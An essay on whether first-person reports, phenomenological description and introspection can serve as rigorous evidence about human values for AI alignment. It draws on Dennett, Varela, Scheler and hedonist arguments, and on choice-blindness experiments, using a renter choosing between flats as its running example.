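# First-person methods as evidence about human values, and whether they can be made rigorous enough for technical use

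## First-person data about values and the standards a technical use sets

First-person data are people's reports of their own experience, feelings, reasons or values. Researchers collect them by surveying people, prompting them at random moments of the day, interviewing them at length about a single decision, or training them to observe their own minds before questioning them. Psychologists, philosophers and neuroscientists have long used such reports to study perception, emotion and consciousness. They might also serve as evidence about human values, which interests people who build AI systems because a system that acts on someone's behalf needs some record of what that person cares about.

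### What a renter's sentence is evidence of

Suppose a woman has looked at two flats. One is large and faces a main road; the other is small and faces a courtyard. She takes the small one and tells a friend, "Quiet matters more to me than size." That sounds like a single fact about her, but a listener could take it as evidence of four different things:

- what she felt, for example that the traffic set her on edge during the viewing;
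- why she chose, meaning what actually moved her towards one flat and away from the other;
- what she will choose when an agent next shows her a big flat above a bar and a small one above a library;
- what she holds important on reflection, once she has thought about how she wants to live and heard whatever counts against it.

Some of these can be true while others are false. Perhaps she was tense on the main road because she had arrived late, and blamed the traffic. Perhaps the traffic did bother her, but she chose because of the rent. She could be right about this choice and still take the large flat next year, when she has a child. She could also keep choosing quiet flats for a decade while thinking, whenever she considers it seriously, that she hides from people too much.

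Each question also needs a different kind of check. A note she made during the viewing is some evidence of what she felt. To find out why she chose as she did, a researcher would have to vary the noise or the rent and see whether her choice changes. A researcher can check a prediction of her next choice by waiting to see what she chooses. There is no outside record of what she holds important on reflection, so the best available test is probably whether her judgement stays the same after she has learned more and thought more about it.

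A value is what a person considers important for its own sake, as distinct from what she chooses. If the renter wants quiet only because she works nights and has to sleep by day, health may be the value and quiet a means to it. A preference ranks one option above another, and a person can state it or show it in a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations of the form "Agent A prefers X to Y". The renter prefers the courtyard flat to the main-road flat, and many values could explain that preference.

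Introspection is forming judgements about one's own current or very recent mental states by attending to them. *Introspection* (Schwitzgebel, 2024) describes it as a way of learning about such states, and most philosophers think that nobody else can learn about them in the same way. A woman who discovers that she is angry by seeing her face in a mirror has not introspected. Philosophers agree on easy cases like this one, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many doubt that people can attend to their mental states or detect them directly at all. Introspection in this sense suits the question of what the renter felt. It is less suited to predicting her next choice, which is not a current mental state, or explaining her last one, whose cause may never have been conscious. When she talks about those, she may be remembering, inferring or guessing, and a listener often cannot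 tell which.

Phenomenology is the disciplined description of experience as a person lives it. The name also refers to the philosophical tradition that developed this practice, begun by Edmund Husserl in the early twentieth century. In *Neurophenomenology*, Lutz and Thompson (2003) describe phenomenology's aim as characterising the "invariants" of experience, the features people can describe both within one form of experience and across several. A phenomenologist would ask the renter to set aside her belief that noise is bad for her, turn her attention from the traffic to how she hears it, and wait to see what she notices.

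### Why AI researchers might want such reports

Value alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make systems act in accordance with human values. Much of this research uses choices as data. A language model produces two answers to a prompt, and a human rater, or sometimes another model, picks the better one. Developers then fit a reward function, a formula that scores answers, to many such picks, and adjust the model until its answers score highly. This method is attractive because picks take little time, are easy to count, and require no theory of the rater's mind.

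A record of someone's choices also leaves out the reasons for them. A renter who chose a courtyard flat may have wanted quiet, a lower rent, or to live near her sister. A home-search assistant that has only her choice on file cannot determine which of these reasons mattered, and each would call for different listings when she moves to another city. Asking her might settle it. She could also tell the assistant things the record doesn't contain, such as that she regrets several of her choices.

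Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, measured how heavily the field relies on preferences. They started from four highly cited papers, gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 in which values were a central concern. Two team members read each paper to answer a list of 13 questions. They found no definition or description of values in 79% of the papers. Preferences stood in for values in 82% of the papers, and principles did in 9%. Researchers treated values as measurable in 90%. In 87%, they relied, openly or tacitly, on utility maximization, meaning they modelled what people want as a score and built the system to make that score as high as possible. The team found no mention in 91% of the papers of which groups' values the system was supposed to follow.

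The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Three of the four starting papers have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles, so a sample built from their citations was likely to include many papers about preferences. The readers also disagreed a good deal. Pairs of readers gave the same answer on whether a paper defines value 75% of the time, but the kappa statistic, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa tends to be low when most answers are the same, as they were here. Smart and colleagues put their overall agreement at around 85%, but the fifteen agreement rates in their own table average about 70%. It seems safe to conclude that most of these influential papers leave values undefined, but it is harder to say whether the share is 79% or 65%.

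Some omissions are deliberate. Burns and colleagues, in one of the sampled papers, state their assumption that a superhuman model can be aligned well enough to avoid catastrophe without first solving human values. The renter's feelings about traffic are irrelevant to that goal, but they become relevant when a system has to do what a particular person would want in cases she has not yet decided.

Smart and colleagues discuss two alternative definitions from the social sciences. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz treats values as beliefs, closely linked to emotions, that guide how people choose actions, and holds that the same basic set recurs in every culture. The anthropologist David Graeber suggested that value is the way people represent the importance of their own actions to themselves, in some socially recognised form. On either definition, a person's own account is relevant evidence, since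 it concerns her beliefs or how she sees her own conduct. But Graeber's definition also implies that an interviewer who talks only to the renter will learn little about the social forms from which she draws her idea of a good home.

### What a report shows

Suppose the assistant's developers do ask the renter, and she answers. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's work suggests a cautious view of what they have learned, though he was writing about consciousness rather than values. *Who's On First?* (Dennett, 2003) describes his method, heterophenomenology, which is the phenomenology of another person rather than oneself. The researcher records what the subject utters, interprets it as speech, and catalogues what she believes about her own experience. The researcher then withholds judgement on whether those beliefs are true and compares them with everything else that can be found out about her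 brain, behaviour and surroundings. The subject has complete authority over how things seem to her, but none over what is really happening in her. Dennett admits that this can feel creepy. If someone bursts into his imaginary laboratory shouting that the building is on fire, he writes down that the subject believes the building is on fire. In the renter's case, he would write that she believes quiet matters more to her than size, and leave open whether quiet influenced her decision about the lease.

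Some philosophers wanted experiences themselves, not just beliefs about them, to count as the basic data. Dennett replies that the researcher loses nothing by stopping at beliefs. If a person has experiences that she does not believe she has, he argues, she can no more report them than an outsider can. If she believes in experiences that she never had, the belief is what needs explaining.

He also thinks that good laboratories already work like this. Subjects who judge whether two drawings show the same object from different angles say that they rotate one of them in their mind's eye. Roger Shepard and his students tested this by timing the answers, and found that the time rose steadily with the angle, at about 60 degrees per second for practised subjects. Even then, Zenon Pylyshyn and others proposed different explanations of the timing. In masked-priming experiments, a word flashes too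 briefly for subjects to notice it. They sincerely deny having seen anything, yet those shown "scared" are more likely to complete the stem "fri" as "fright". Their reports accurately describe how things seemed to them but are a poor guide to what influenced their answers. The renter's account of her decision could likewise be accurate about how it seemed to her and unreliable about what influenced it.

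Several critics find this too neutral. Alvin Goldman objected that scientists do in practice rely on what subjects believe about their own experience. David Chalmers preferred to accept a report as a guide to the person's experience unless there is a specific reason to doubt it, a middle course that the psychologist Max Velmans calls critical phenomenology. Velmans (2007) holds in *Heterophenomenology Versus Critical Phenomenology* that psychologists already commonly do this, and adds that an experimenter's observations of other people also begin as the experimenter's own experience. Dennett challenged both men to name an experiment that their policy permits and his forbids. Chalmers conceded that the two views allow the same experiments but said that they differ over how to interpret the results.

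In a laboratory, that may leave little to argue about, but it leaves more when an assistant has to send the renter a list of flats tonight. Its developers cannot suspend judgement until the science is settled. They have to decide whether to treat her words as evidence until something contradicts them or disregard them until something confirms them. Velmans's rule gives them a default, which Dennett's neutrality alone does not.

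The neuroscientist Francisco Varela argues in *Neurophenomenology* (1996) that disciplined first-person accounts should help to validate a theory of the brain, with descriptions and measurements constraining each other. Psychologists had already tried introspection and failed to agree, for instance on whether visual imagery plays a role in problem solving. Varela blamed their procedure. Experimenters told observers what to look for, the reports drifted towards the theory behind each study, and the discussion turned into arguments about authority. His remedy was to train people to suspend their expectations of what they should find, and then to put their descriptions into a public form that others can check. In his view, rigour depends on whether a method leads to shared validation, and both first-person and third-person research can have it or lack it.

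Lutz and Thompson, who continued the programme, add that people differ in how well they observe their own experience and that training can improve them. They also grant that reports can be biased or inaccurate, and that producing a report may change the experience it describes. They claim a little less than Varela did, presenting first-person data as a "heuristic" for describing brain activity, whereas he had insisted that the accounts should be more than heuristic.

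An example shows how the two camps differ. Suppose the renter, after some training, reports that loudness never bothered her much and that she cannot stand waiting for the next noise. For Varela, a description like this can correct a theory by showing that developers who measured quiet in decibels picked the wrong variable. Dennett would record it as an interesting belief, then test other renters with a steady hum and with scattered bangs. Varela could run the same test, but the two would disagree about how to respond if the results contradicted her. Dennett would try to explain why she believes something false, while Varela, who gives experience and measurement equal standing, would want to re-examine the measurements as well.

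Dennett thinks training might help subjects express what they experience, but he worries about investigators becoming too close to them. Varela and Jonathan Shear had described the ideal investigator as an "empathic resonator" who meets the subject on common ground. Dennett replied that two people in such a relationship can talk each other into beliefs that do not survive proper probing. He cites Clever Hans, the horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to cues its questioners gave without knowing it. The danger is greater with values than with arithmetic, because an observer can work out the right answer to a sum independently.

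### Five standards for technical use

A scientist can treat a doubtful first-person report as a lead to investigate. Developers who use such reports to build or test a system will act on them, often for many people at once, so their methods need to meet five standards. A method can meet some of these and fail others.

1. Accuracy against an independent criterion. Something other than the report has to bear it out. Psychologists call the general property validity, the degree to which a measure captures what researchers intend it to capture. If traffic noise really drove the renter's decision, the main-road flat should appeal to her more when she views it on a day when the road is closed.

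2. Repeatability, which psychologists call reliability: the measure should agree with itself across occasions, interviewers and coders. When a different interviewer asks her a month later, she should still rank quiet above size unless something in her life has changed. People can repeat a false story very faithfully, so this standard cannot replace accuracy.

3. Comparability across people. A system that weighs one person's concerns against another's needs their answers to share a scale. If the renter and her flatmate both rate the importance of quiet at eight out of ten, the two eights should stand for roughly the same strength of concern.

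4. Prediction of new cases. Her statement should help the assistant to guess which of two unfamiliar flats she will take, and to guess better than it could from her past choices alone. The comparison matters, because a report that only restates the record adds nothing for the trouble of collecting it.

5. Resistance to suggestion or manipulation. The influence may be accidental, as with Clever Hans, or somebody may profit from it. The renter should not end up ranking quiet first because an interviewer nodded whenever she mentioned it, or because the letting agent has a courtyard flat to fill.

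## Philosophical descriptions of how values are experienced

The renter had no training in observing herself when she made her remark about quiet. Phenomenologists have a procedure for examining an experience more closely, and several of them have concluded that people become aware of what is valuable through feeling, roughly as they become aware of colour through sight. If so, a good description of what the renter felt would also be evidence about her values.

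### A broken promise, described step by step

Suppose a letting agent promised to hold a flat for a renter until Friday, then let it to someone else on Wednesday. The renter is indignant.

As with the traffic noise, a phenomenologist would first have her set her assumptions aside. She stops asking whether the agent really wronged her, or whether promises bind anyone, and attends to his conduct as it appears to her. Husserl called this bracketing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Phenomenology* (2021) compares it to writing the number two without a plus or minus sign. She can still study the experience and its object, but she doesn't judge whether the object exists as it appears.

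Next she describes what she finds. Her face is hot and her thoughts keep going back to Wednesday. The agent appears to her as someone who owed her something and could have kept his word, and she wants him to admit it. Her description covers both the feeling and what it is about. Phenomenologists call the way an experience is about something "intentionality", and it is their main subject.

Then she varies the case in imagination, taking away one part at a time and asking whether what remains is still indignation:

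- She finds a better flat on Thursday, so the broken promise costs her nothing. She can still be indignant.
- The agent broke his promise to a stranger. She can be indignant on the stranger's behalf.
- The flat burned down on Tuesday and nobody was at fault. She is disappointed, but there is no one to be indignant with.
- She judges that the agent did wrong and feels nothing whatever about it. That is a verdict, and hardly indignation.

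Husserl called a part that can be removed a "piece" and a part that cannot a "moment". In the renter's indignation, her loss is a piece. Her displeasure and the appearance of somebody's wrongdoing are moments, so every case of indignation should contain both. According to the encyclopedia, guilt likewise disappears if one removes either the distress or the thought of having done wrong.

Husserl thought that imaginative variation yields necessary truths about any possible subject, not merely facts about the limits of human imagination. Analytic philosophers who use introspection usually offer only generalisations about human psychology, which further cases could overturn. A sceptic might suspect that imaginative variation mostly uncovers rules for using a word. For example, English speakers would not call a cold verdict "indignation", whatever the renter experienced.

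Even on the sceptic's reading, an interviewer can learn from the exercise to ask the renter whom she blames and for what, since the amount of money she lost won't show that. But the analysis of indignation describes a kind of experience. A home-search assistant needs to know how much honesty matters to this particular renter compared with the rent, and it can't learn that from the analysis.

### Feelings as a way of finding out what is good

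Franz Brentano, who taught Husserl, proposed in 1889 that people learn what is good through love that they experience as correct. He compared this love to judgement. Some judgements are blind habit, while others seem evident to the person making them, such as the judgement that nothing can both exist and not exist. He thought that likings divide in the same way. A taste for a certain food is a blind impulse, but a person who loves knowledge experiences that love as correct. If another species loved error for its own sake and hated insight, Brentano argued, people would say that it loved the wrong thing, not just that its tastes were different. On his account, a thing is good if it is correct to love it, and better than another if it is correct to prefer it.

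However, fanatics also experience their loves as correct. Brentano could answer that these loves only seem correct, but then the renter needs a way to tell real correctness from apparent correctness, and on this answer the two may feel the same to her.

Max Scheler, writing between 1913 and 1916, gave feeling an even larger role. He held that people grasp values directly, before they encounter any particular thing that has them, through what he called intentional feelings. He considered loving and hating the basic ones, and thought that people also grasp which of two values is higher when they prefer one to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists his four ranks of value from lowest to highest: the agreeable and disagreeable; vital values such as the noble and the vulgar; spiritual values such as beauty and truth; and the holy and unholy. Scheler left moral values off the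 list because he thought they belong to actions that bring about the listed values.

He also gave five marks of a higher value. It lasts longer, depends less on other values, and satisfies more deeply. It is also harder to divide. Half a length of cloth is worth about half as much as the whole, but this is not true of half a painting. Finally, it is less relative to a particular kind of creature, whereas the agreeable exists only for beings with senses. Scheler thought people see the rank of values in the act of preferring, rather than by calculating it from these marks, so someone who sees a different order has no neutral calculation to appeal to.

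Phenomenologists who take emotion seriously disagree about what it does. Dietrich von Hildebrand, whose view was close to Scheler's, described feeling outrage when he saw a child mistreated in the street. He wrote that the outrage was a response to a vulgarity and brutality he had already grasped. Husserl's followers hold instead that being outraged simply is seeing the treatment as brutal. They add that what a person sees as valuable depends partly on her history, interests and commitments, whereas Scheler held that values are the same for everyone and never change.

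This affects how useful a record of someone's emotions is as evidence of the values they perceive. If Husserl's followers are right, the renter's indignation directly shows how good or bad the agent's conduct appears to her. If von Hildebrand is right, two tenants might grasp the same dishonesty but respond differently, one with anger and the other with a shrug. An assistant that logged only their emotions would then wrongly conclude that the second tenant did not see the dishonesty.

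Husserl later came to think that the same value can be infinitely more significant for one person than for another. His example was a mother's love for her child, which binds her to protect the child even when this leads to a worse result overall. This is a problem for the standard of comparability, because if some commitments are absolute for the people who hold them, no common scale can measure how much more the mother cares about her child than the renter cares about quiet.

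Two more recent philosophers make a weaker claim, that emotions or desires are appearances of value. Christine Tappolet treats emotions as a kind of perception. Someone's fear presents a dog as fearsome and can persist after they have judged the dog harmless, just as two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after someone has measured them and found them equal. Graham Oddie holds that to want something is for it to seem good. Appearances can mislead, so on either view the renter can be wrong about what is valuable. Still, each view gives an interviewer some reason to treat the renter's wants or feelings as evidence until there is reason to doubt them. Velmans recommended a similar default for reports of experience generally.

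### The argument that introspection shows pleasure to be good

Some philosophers think that one value needs no such caution. The best-developed version of their argument comes from Sinhababu, in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*. He relies on what he calls phenomenal introspection, which is introspection directed only at what an experience is like. His premises run as follows:

1. The reliability of a process is the probability that the beliefs it generates are true. A process that generates 1,000 beliefs, of which 954 are true, is 95.4% reliable.
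2. Phenomenal introspection is reliable when it generates the belief that pleasure is good.
3. No other process is independently reliable in generating moral beliefs, meaning reliable without a supply of true moral beliefs to start from.

Conclusion: pleasure is probably the only good thing.

Sinhababu supports the second premise with an analogy. Someone who attends to a sound notices its volume, and someone who attends to a pleasure notices that it is good. He argues that because introspection is accurate about volume, we have inductive reason to trust it about goodness, just as Galileo had reason to trust a telescope about Jupiter's moons once it had proved accurate about distant things on Earth. *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, a companion paper, points out that even Schwitzgebel, a leading sceptic about introspection, concedes that people can tell when they are in serious pain.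 Sinhababu adds that when he occasionally doubts whether pleasure is good, he eats or drinks something pleasant and is convinced again.

The third premise rests mainly on moral disagreement. In the *Odyssey*, Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with his mother's suitors, and Homer includes this in a happy ending. Many societies have thought genocide permissible. When people contradict one another about an objective matter, at least one side is wrong, so disagreement on this scale means the usual ways of forming moral beliefs produce a lot of error. Sinhababu also argues that evolution shaped these ways of forming beliefs to help people survive and reproduce, and that there is no obvious reason this would make the beliefs accurate.

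Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, then publishing as Sharon Hewitt, reaches a similar conclusion from the meaning of "good". Hewitt (2008), in *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism*, argues in effect:

1. All positive experiences share a felt quality that people can describe accurately only as goodness.
2. People get their concept of intrinsic goodness from experiencing this quality.

Conclusion: it is true by virtue of the concept that an experience with this quality is intrinsically good.

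The philosopher G. E. Moore had a test for definitions like this. If "good" simply meant "pleasant", it would make no sense to ask whether some pleasure is good, but the question does seem to make sense. Hewitt answers that people who ask it are often thinking of the pleasure's effects, or have transferred to the pleasure the badness of something they associate with it.

A critic can accept that the renter enjoys the silence of the courtyard but deny that she has observed its goodness. Perhaps she has only found out that she likes it. Carlsmith, in *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, develops a closely related objection through an imaginary nihilist, who thinks that nothing is really good or bad. The nihilist agrees that pleasure feels good and that people know this directly, but she points out that this only describes what pleasure is like and leaves open whether anyone should promote it. The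 analogy with volume or the brightness of yellow fails here, because being worth promoting does not seem to be part of how pleasure feels in the way that brightness is part of how yellow looks.

Sinhababu responds to both versions of the objection. Fred Feldman holds that pleasure is fundamentally an attitude, which would support the critic who says that introspection finds only liking. Sinhababu replies that experiences also have a hedonic tone, a felt pleasantness or unpleasantness, and that introspection reveals the goodness of this tone whatever attitude comes with it. If there are several basic kinds of tone, as some people think, he suggests that there are also several kinds of goodness.

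He answers the charge that introspection cannot detect moral value by arguing that moral value and pleasure are the same thing, so anyone who detects one detects the other. He proposes that calling something good means saying that it should please every possible being with moral feelings. A feeling is as it should be when it is accurate, and a representation is accurate when it is the same as its object, as when a quotation repeats the original words. Since only pleasure is the same as pleasure, he concludes that pleasure is what should please everyone and is therefore goodness.

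The reply is substantive, but its step about accuracy is doubtful. Fear of a dog seems accurate if the dog is dangerous, whether or not the dog is also afraid. The reply also changes what the argument depends on. Carlsmith observes that once a philosopher has equated goodness with something in the natural world, the argument rests on that equation, and direct acquaintance with pleasure adds little. He makes the same point about Rawlette, whose argument depends mostly on a definition of goodness. The renter can learn by introspection that she is enjoying the silence, but not whether "good" means what Rawlette or Sinhababu takes it to mean.

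The argument would also rule out most reports about values. A developer who accepted the third premise would keep what the renter says about her pleasures and pains and discount what she says about honesty, her sister or running her own life. Carlsmith imagines a physicist, Phoebe, who has signed a public refusal ever to enter an experience machine. Her neighbour Allan, a convinced hedonist, drugs her and puts her in one because she will have more pleasure there. Hedonists can argue that Allan should not do this in practice, but only by appealing to pleasure and pain. They cannot give Phoebe's refusal any weight of its own, even though it is a very clear statement of her values.

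### Whether moral experiences have anything in common

Sinhababu and Rawlette assume that all pleasures share a felt quality. Philosophers similarly dispute whether all moral experiences have something in common. Maurice Mandelbaum argued in 1955 that every moral judgement rests on a sense that some response does or does not fit what the situation demands. If the renter finds a neighbour's wallet on the stairs, she feels a demand to return it that seems to come from the situation and not from anything she wants. Mandelbaum called this a direct moral experience. Her judgement that the letting agent behaved badly is "removed", because it concerns someone else's conduct, but he thought it also involves a sense of fit.

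Walter Sinnott-Armstrong disagrees, arguing that judgements about harm, hierarchy, reciprocity and impurity do not feel alike, and that even judgements about different kinds of harm may not. He thinks descriptions like Mandelbaum's are either too narrow to cover every moral obligation or too broad to pick out anything special to morality, since a bright yellow hat at a funeral is also unfitting. Michael Gill worries that moral experience may vary from person to person and may already be shaped by the moral theory each person holds. If so, moral experience cannot serve as neutral evidence for choosing between theories.

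Horgan and Timmons (2008), in *Prolegomena to a future phenomenology of morals*, answer some of these doubts and side with the view that moral experiences have something in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even if Mandelbaum is wrong about moral judgements in general, he could still be right that direct experiences of obligation share a distinctive character.

Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that moral experience may support some parts of morality and not others. That seems right, so a survey that asks people how strongly they feel that something matters could be adding together disgust, loyalty and a sense of fairness as if they were amounts of one thing. Until someone shows that they are, it would be safer to record what each feeling is about and keep the kinds separate.

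### When two careful describers disagree

One of Mandelbaum's examples shows how such a disagreement can arise over a single case. Years ago, a colleague saved your job from a vindictive administrator. Now a supervisor asks whether that colleague is suited to their present post. You think not, and you say so. Followers of the philosopher W. D. Ross say that you will regret being in this position and also feel some remorse, because you have left a real duty of gratitude unfulfilled. When Mandelbaum imagined himself in the same position, he found regret but no remorse, and he concluded that gratitude was irrelevant to the supervisor's question.

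More imaginative variation is unlikely to help, since each side has already tried it and would probably get the same result again. One alternative is a phenomenal contrast argument, in which the describers agree that two experiences differ and then look for the best explanation of the difference. In Susanna Siegel's example, someone learns to recognise pine trees, and the forest then looks different to them. Siegel argues that this is because they now see the trees *as* pines. This method relies less on introspection, which only has to detect that something has changed.

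Preston Werner applied the contrast method to morality. He imagines two people who watch some youths set fire to a cat. Norma reacts with normal empathy, and Pathos lacks the capacity for it. Their experiences differ, and Werner thinks the best explanation is that Norma literally sees the wrongness. Pekka Väyrynen replies that Norma may see only what Pathos sees and then instantly and spontaneously make a moral judgement, which he considers a simpler explanation. The contrast method therefore turns the disagreement into one about which explanation is better, and there are at least ordinary standards for arguing about that, but what Norma sees remains an open question.

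Horgan and Timmons argue that, for a variety of moral experiences, nobody can tell by introspection alone, even with the help of contrasts, whether the experience presents itself as revealing an objective moral fact. If they are right, two people whose descriptions disagree on this point should both withdraw their claims about it.

The dispute about remorse looks easier to settle, because remorse should affect what people do. Someone who feels remorse would probably want to make amends, perhaps by apologising to the colleague or helping them find another post, while someone who feels only regret would wish the question had never come up. Interviewers trained not to suggest answers could collect accounts of real episodes from people who have never heard of Ross or Mandelbaum, and researchers could then check whether those who describe remorse go on to make amends. This could show that both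 philosophers described themselves accurately but were wrong to generalise, though it would not establish whether remorse is the fitting response, which is what they most wanted to know.

Phenomenologists have disagreed about whether people find values or make them, which gives some idea of how repeatable their method is. Scheler described values as fixed and independent of anyone's choices. Jean-Paul Sartre held that people create values by choosing freely. Emmanuel Levinas described an obligation that arises on meeting another person's face, before any valuing or choosing. All three worked in the tradition Husserl founded, although they did not all follow his procedure closely. The distinctions they drew, such as that between an emotion and the value it responds to, have held up better than their general theories.

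### Material values in AI alignment

Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, describes the same reliance on preferences that Smart and colleagues measured. Han, Kelly and colleagues have tried to replace this reliance with a theory like Scheler's. They proposed it at an information-systems conference in *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence Alignment with Human Values* (2020) and published a journal version, *Aligning artificial intelligence with human values* (2022).

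Han and colleagues combine the theory of material values with the idea of technological mediation. "Material" here means having a definite content, in contrast to Kant's purely formal principles of duty. Technological mediation is the idea that technologies help to shape how their users perceive the world and act in it. Han and colleagues conclude that it is possible to define a finite set of human values and adapt it to the stable life tasks that AI systems will perform. They also expect technological mediation to help bring designers and users into alignment, and offer a set of common principles for understanding the problem.

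The idea that values form a finite and stable set is attractive because developers would not have to reconstruct them from millions of separate choices, and a system could respect a value that its user's past choices do not show. Finding a home, for example, is plausibly a stable life task.

The abstract of the 2022 paper names none of the values and none of the tasks. It also mentions no way of deciding whose descriptions count when they conflict, no measure of how strongly a person holds a value, and no trial on a working system. Scheler's ranking would fill only part of this gap. It orders kinds of value without specifying how much of a lower one is worth giving up for a higher one, and it gives little help when the competing goods are of the same kind, as they mostly are in the renter's choice. A quiet bedroom and a spacious living room are both agreeable, and both may benefit her health,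 so an assistant using Scheler's four ranks would still have to ask her which flat she wanted to see.

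## Experiments on whether people know why they chose

A renter asked which flat she wants will usually give a reason too, and a home-search assistant could use that reason to pick its next listings. This works only if the reason she gives is the one that led to her choice. She can't check that by attending more closely to her experience, because a mistaken explanation may feel the same as a correct one. Psychologists have tried to address this problem by setting up choices whose causes they partly know or control, then asking people to explain what they did.

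### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described the best-known case against such explanations in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. Posing as consumer researchers in a shop, they laid four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 shoppers which pair was the best quality. Shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when interviewers asked directly whether it could have made a difference, virtually all said no.

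Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people may have little or no direct introspective access to higher-order mental processes, such as judging and choosing. They thought that a person who gives a reason is consulting a theory about what usually makes people act that way. The shopper believes that people prefer stockings for their quality, so she says quality was her reason. Such a report is correct only when the theory happens to fit the case. A stranger who held the same theory could have given the same reason.

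This suggested a test in which researchers describe the situation to observers, ask them to predict how participants will react, and compare the observers' answers with the participants' own explanations. If the participants are no more accurate than the observers, they seem to have no private source of information.

Adair and Spinner (1981) objected in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* that this comparison is confounded. Participants and observers might agree because both are guessing, or because the participants introspected correctly and the observers guessed correctly. Adair and Spinner also considered the review of earlier research selective, and argued that the results could reflect demand characteristics, the cues from which participants infer what answer an experimenter expects. For example, a shopper who has just agreed to judge quality would look foolish if she said that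 she liked the pair on the right because it was on the right.

A more recent philosophical critique, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. Suppose a shopper feels each pair from left to right and switches to the new one unless it seems worse than the one before. She will tend to choose a pair on the right. She might describe every step accurately and still sincerely deny that position influenced her, because she never thought about position.

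The objection defends introspection, but it doesn't help the assistant much. If the top listing on a page gets more clicks regardless of what it is, the developers need to know that, and a renter who accurately describes her deliberation can't tell them. But a position effect describes the shoppers as a group. Some of those who took the right-hand pair would have taken it wherever it lay, so some of those who denied that position influenced them could have been right.

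The experiment shows that something can sway people's choices without their knowing it. It is much weaker evidence for the general claim that people don't know why they choose, because the options had no real differences to report. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) discusses a review that found tests comparing participants with observers were still inconclusive by 1988. The reviewer doubted that refining the tests would help.

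### Explaining a choice one did not make

A group at Lund University in Sweden looked for a case in which an explanation had to be false. If someone explains why she picked a face that she actually rejected, nobody needs a theory of introspection to see that something has gone wrong. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) introduced the method in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. It goes like this:

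1. The experimenter holds up two cards, each with a photograph of a woman's face. On some trials a second card, showing the opposite face, is hidden behind each one.
2. The participant points to the face she finds more attractive.
3. The experimenter lays the cards face down and slides one over to her. On the trick trials this is the hidden card, so she receives the face she turned down.
4. She picks it up, looks at it, and explains why she chose it.

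Each of the 120 participants judged 15 pairs of faces, and the experimenter switched the faces in three of the pairs. Participants knew they would have to explain some of their choices, but not which ones. They reported the switch at the time in only 13% of cases. The total was at most 26% even with the switches they claimed in later interviews to have noticed. Johansson and colleagues named the effect choice blindness. Lund University's *Choice Blindness summary* (2011) presents it as a way to intervene between a person's decision and its outcome.

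Many of the explanations for switched faces sound ordinary. One participant said a face she had rejected looked very kind and reminded her of a good friend. Johansson and colleagues had expected people to sound less emotional, less specific and less certain when they defended a choice they hadn't made. Independent raters who didn't know which reports were about switched faces found no difference on any of the three.

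The follow-up looked for subtler differences between genuine and false explanations. Eighty people produced 480 reports, and after removing detected switches and unusable recordings, the team had 228 genuine explanations and 163 false ones. They counted words associated with features such as certainty and emotion, and used a computer program to compare the reports based on which words tended to occur together. Some participants gave short answers, averaging 20 words. With others, the experimenter nodded, smiled and asked what else they had thought of, which raised the average to 97 words. The team found very few differences between genuine and false explanations across these analyses.

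The comparison shows that nobody should expect to recognise a false explanation by how it sounds. It doesn't show that the genuine explanations were made up as well, because in both cases the participant was holding a photograph and talking about it. If she says that a woman has lovely eyes, she may be describing what she sees, and she would use similar words for either face. An interviewer can also elicit five times as much false explanation by nodding while the participant talks.

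Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tried the trick on moral opinions, which matter more to people than strangers' faces. They gave 160 people a paper survey on a clipboard and asked them to rate how far they agreed with statements about moral principles or current controversies. When a respondent turned the page, a slip with some of the original statements stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed reversed versions underneath. The ratings didn't change, so a person who had agreed that something was permissible now appeared to have agreed that it was not. The researchers then asked respondents to read some of the statements aloud and defend their answers. Each person faced two reversals, and 69% missed at least one. Many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes earlier.

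This would worry anyone who collects moral opinions to train a system. But a survey rating may only weakly express a person's view, and a fluent argument for the other side may show that she can see both sides. It is also unclear whether those who said nothing had really noticed nothing.

### Noticing a switch without mentioning it

Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Digest that interviews after the face experiment had ruled out the possibility that people noticed but were afraid to speak up. Grassi and colleagues (2025) tested that possibility more directly in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*.

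Their first experiment had 41 participants and used a computer instead of sleight of hand. On each of 30 trials, people saw two colour photographs and chose the one they thought had scored higher for beauty in a photography contest. On 16 trials they had to explain the choice, and on eight of those the computer showed them the photograph they had not chosen. It stayed on screen for five seconds before they spoke, while a camera measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Afterwards the researchers told participants about the switches, showed them all the pairs, and asked them to mark the switched ones. In the second experiment, 23 people did much the same with black-and-white photographs of women's faces.

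| | Colour photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 41 | 23 |
| Switches called out at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Switches identified afterwards | 84% | 43% |
| Unmentioned switches identified afterwards | 83% (115 of 138) | 29% (20 of 68) |
| Switches neither called out nor identified | 7% | 26% |

Ten people never mentioned a switch during the photograph experiment. Afterwards, they identified nearly as many switches as everyone else, and nine of them said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. One had been visibly surprised by the first two wrong pictures, then gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Others thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the computer had made an error.

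Grassi and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the memory test, which is that people already knew about the trick when they took it. Someone who had missed a switch could remember which picture she had talked about, see that she much preferred the other, and infer that the two had been switched. Better evidence comes from before the reveal, when the researchers asked whether anything about the experiment had seemed special. Of the 41 participants, 30 mentioned the changed pictures, including some who had said nothing about them during the trials.

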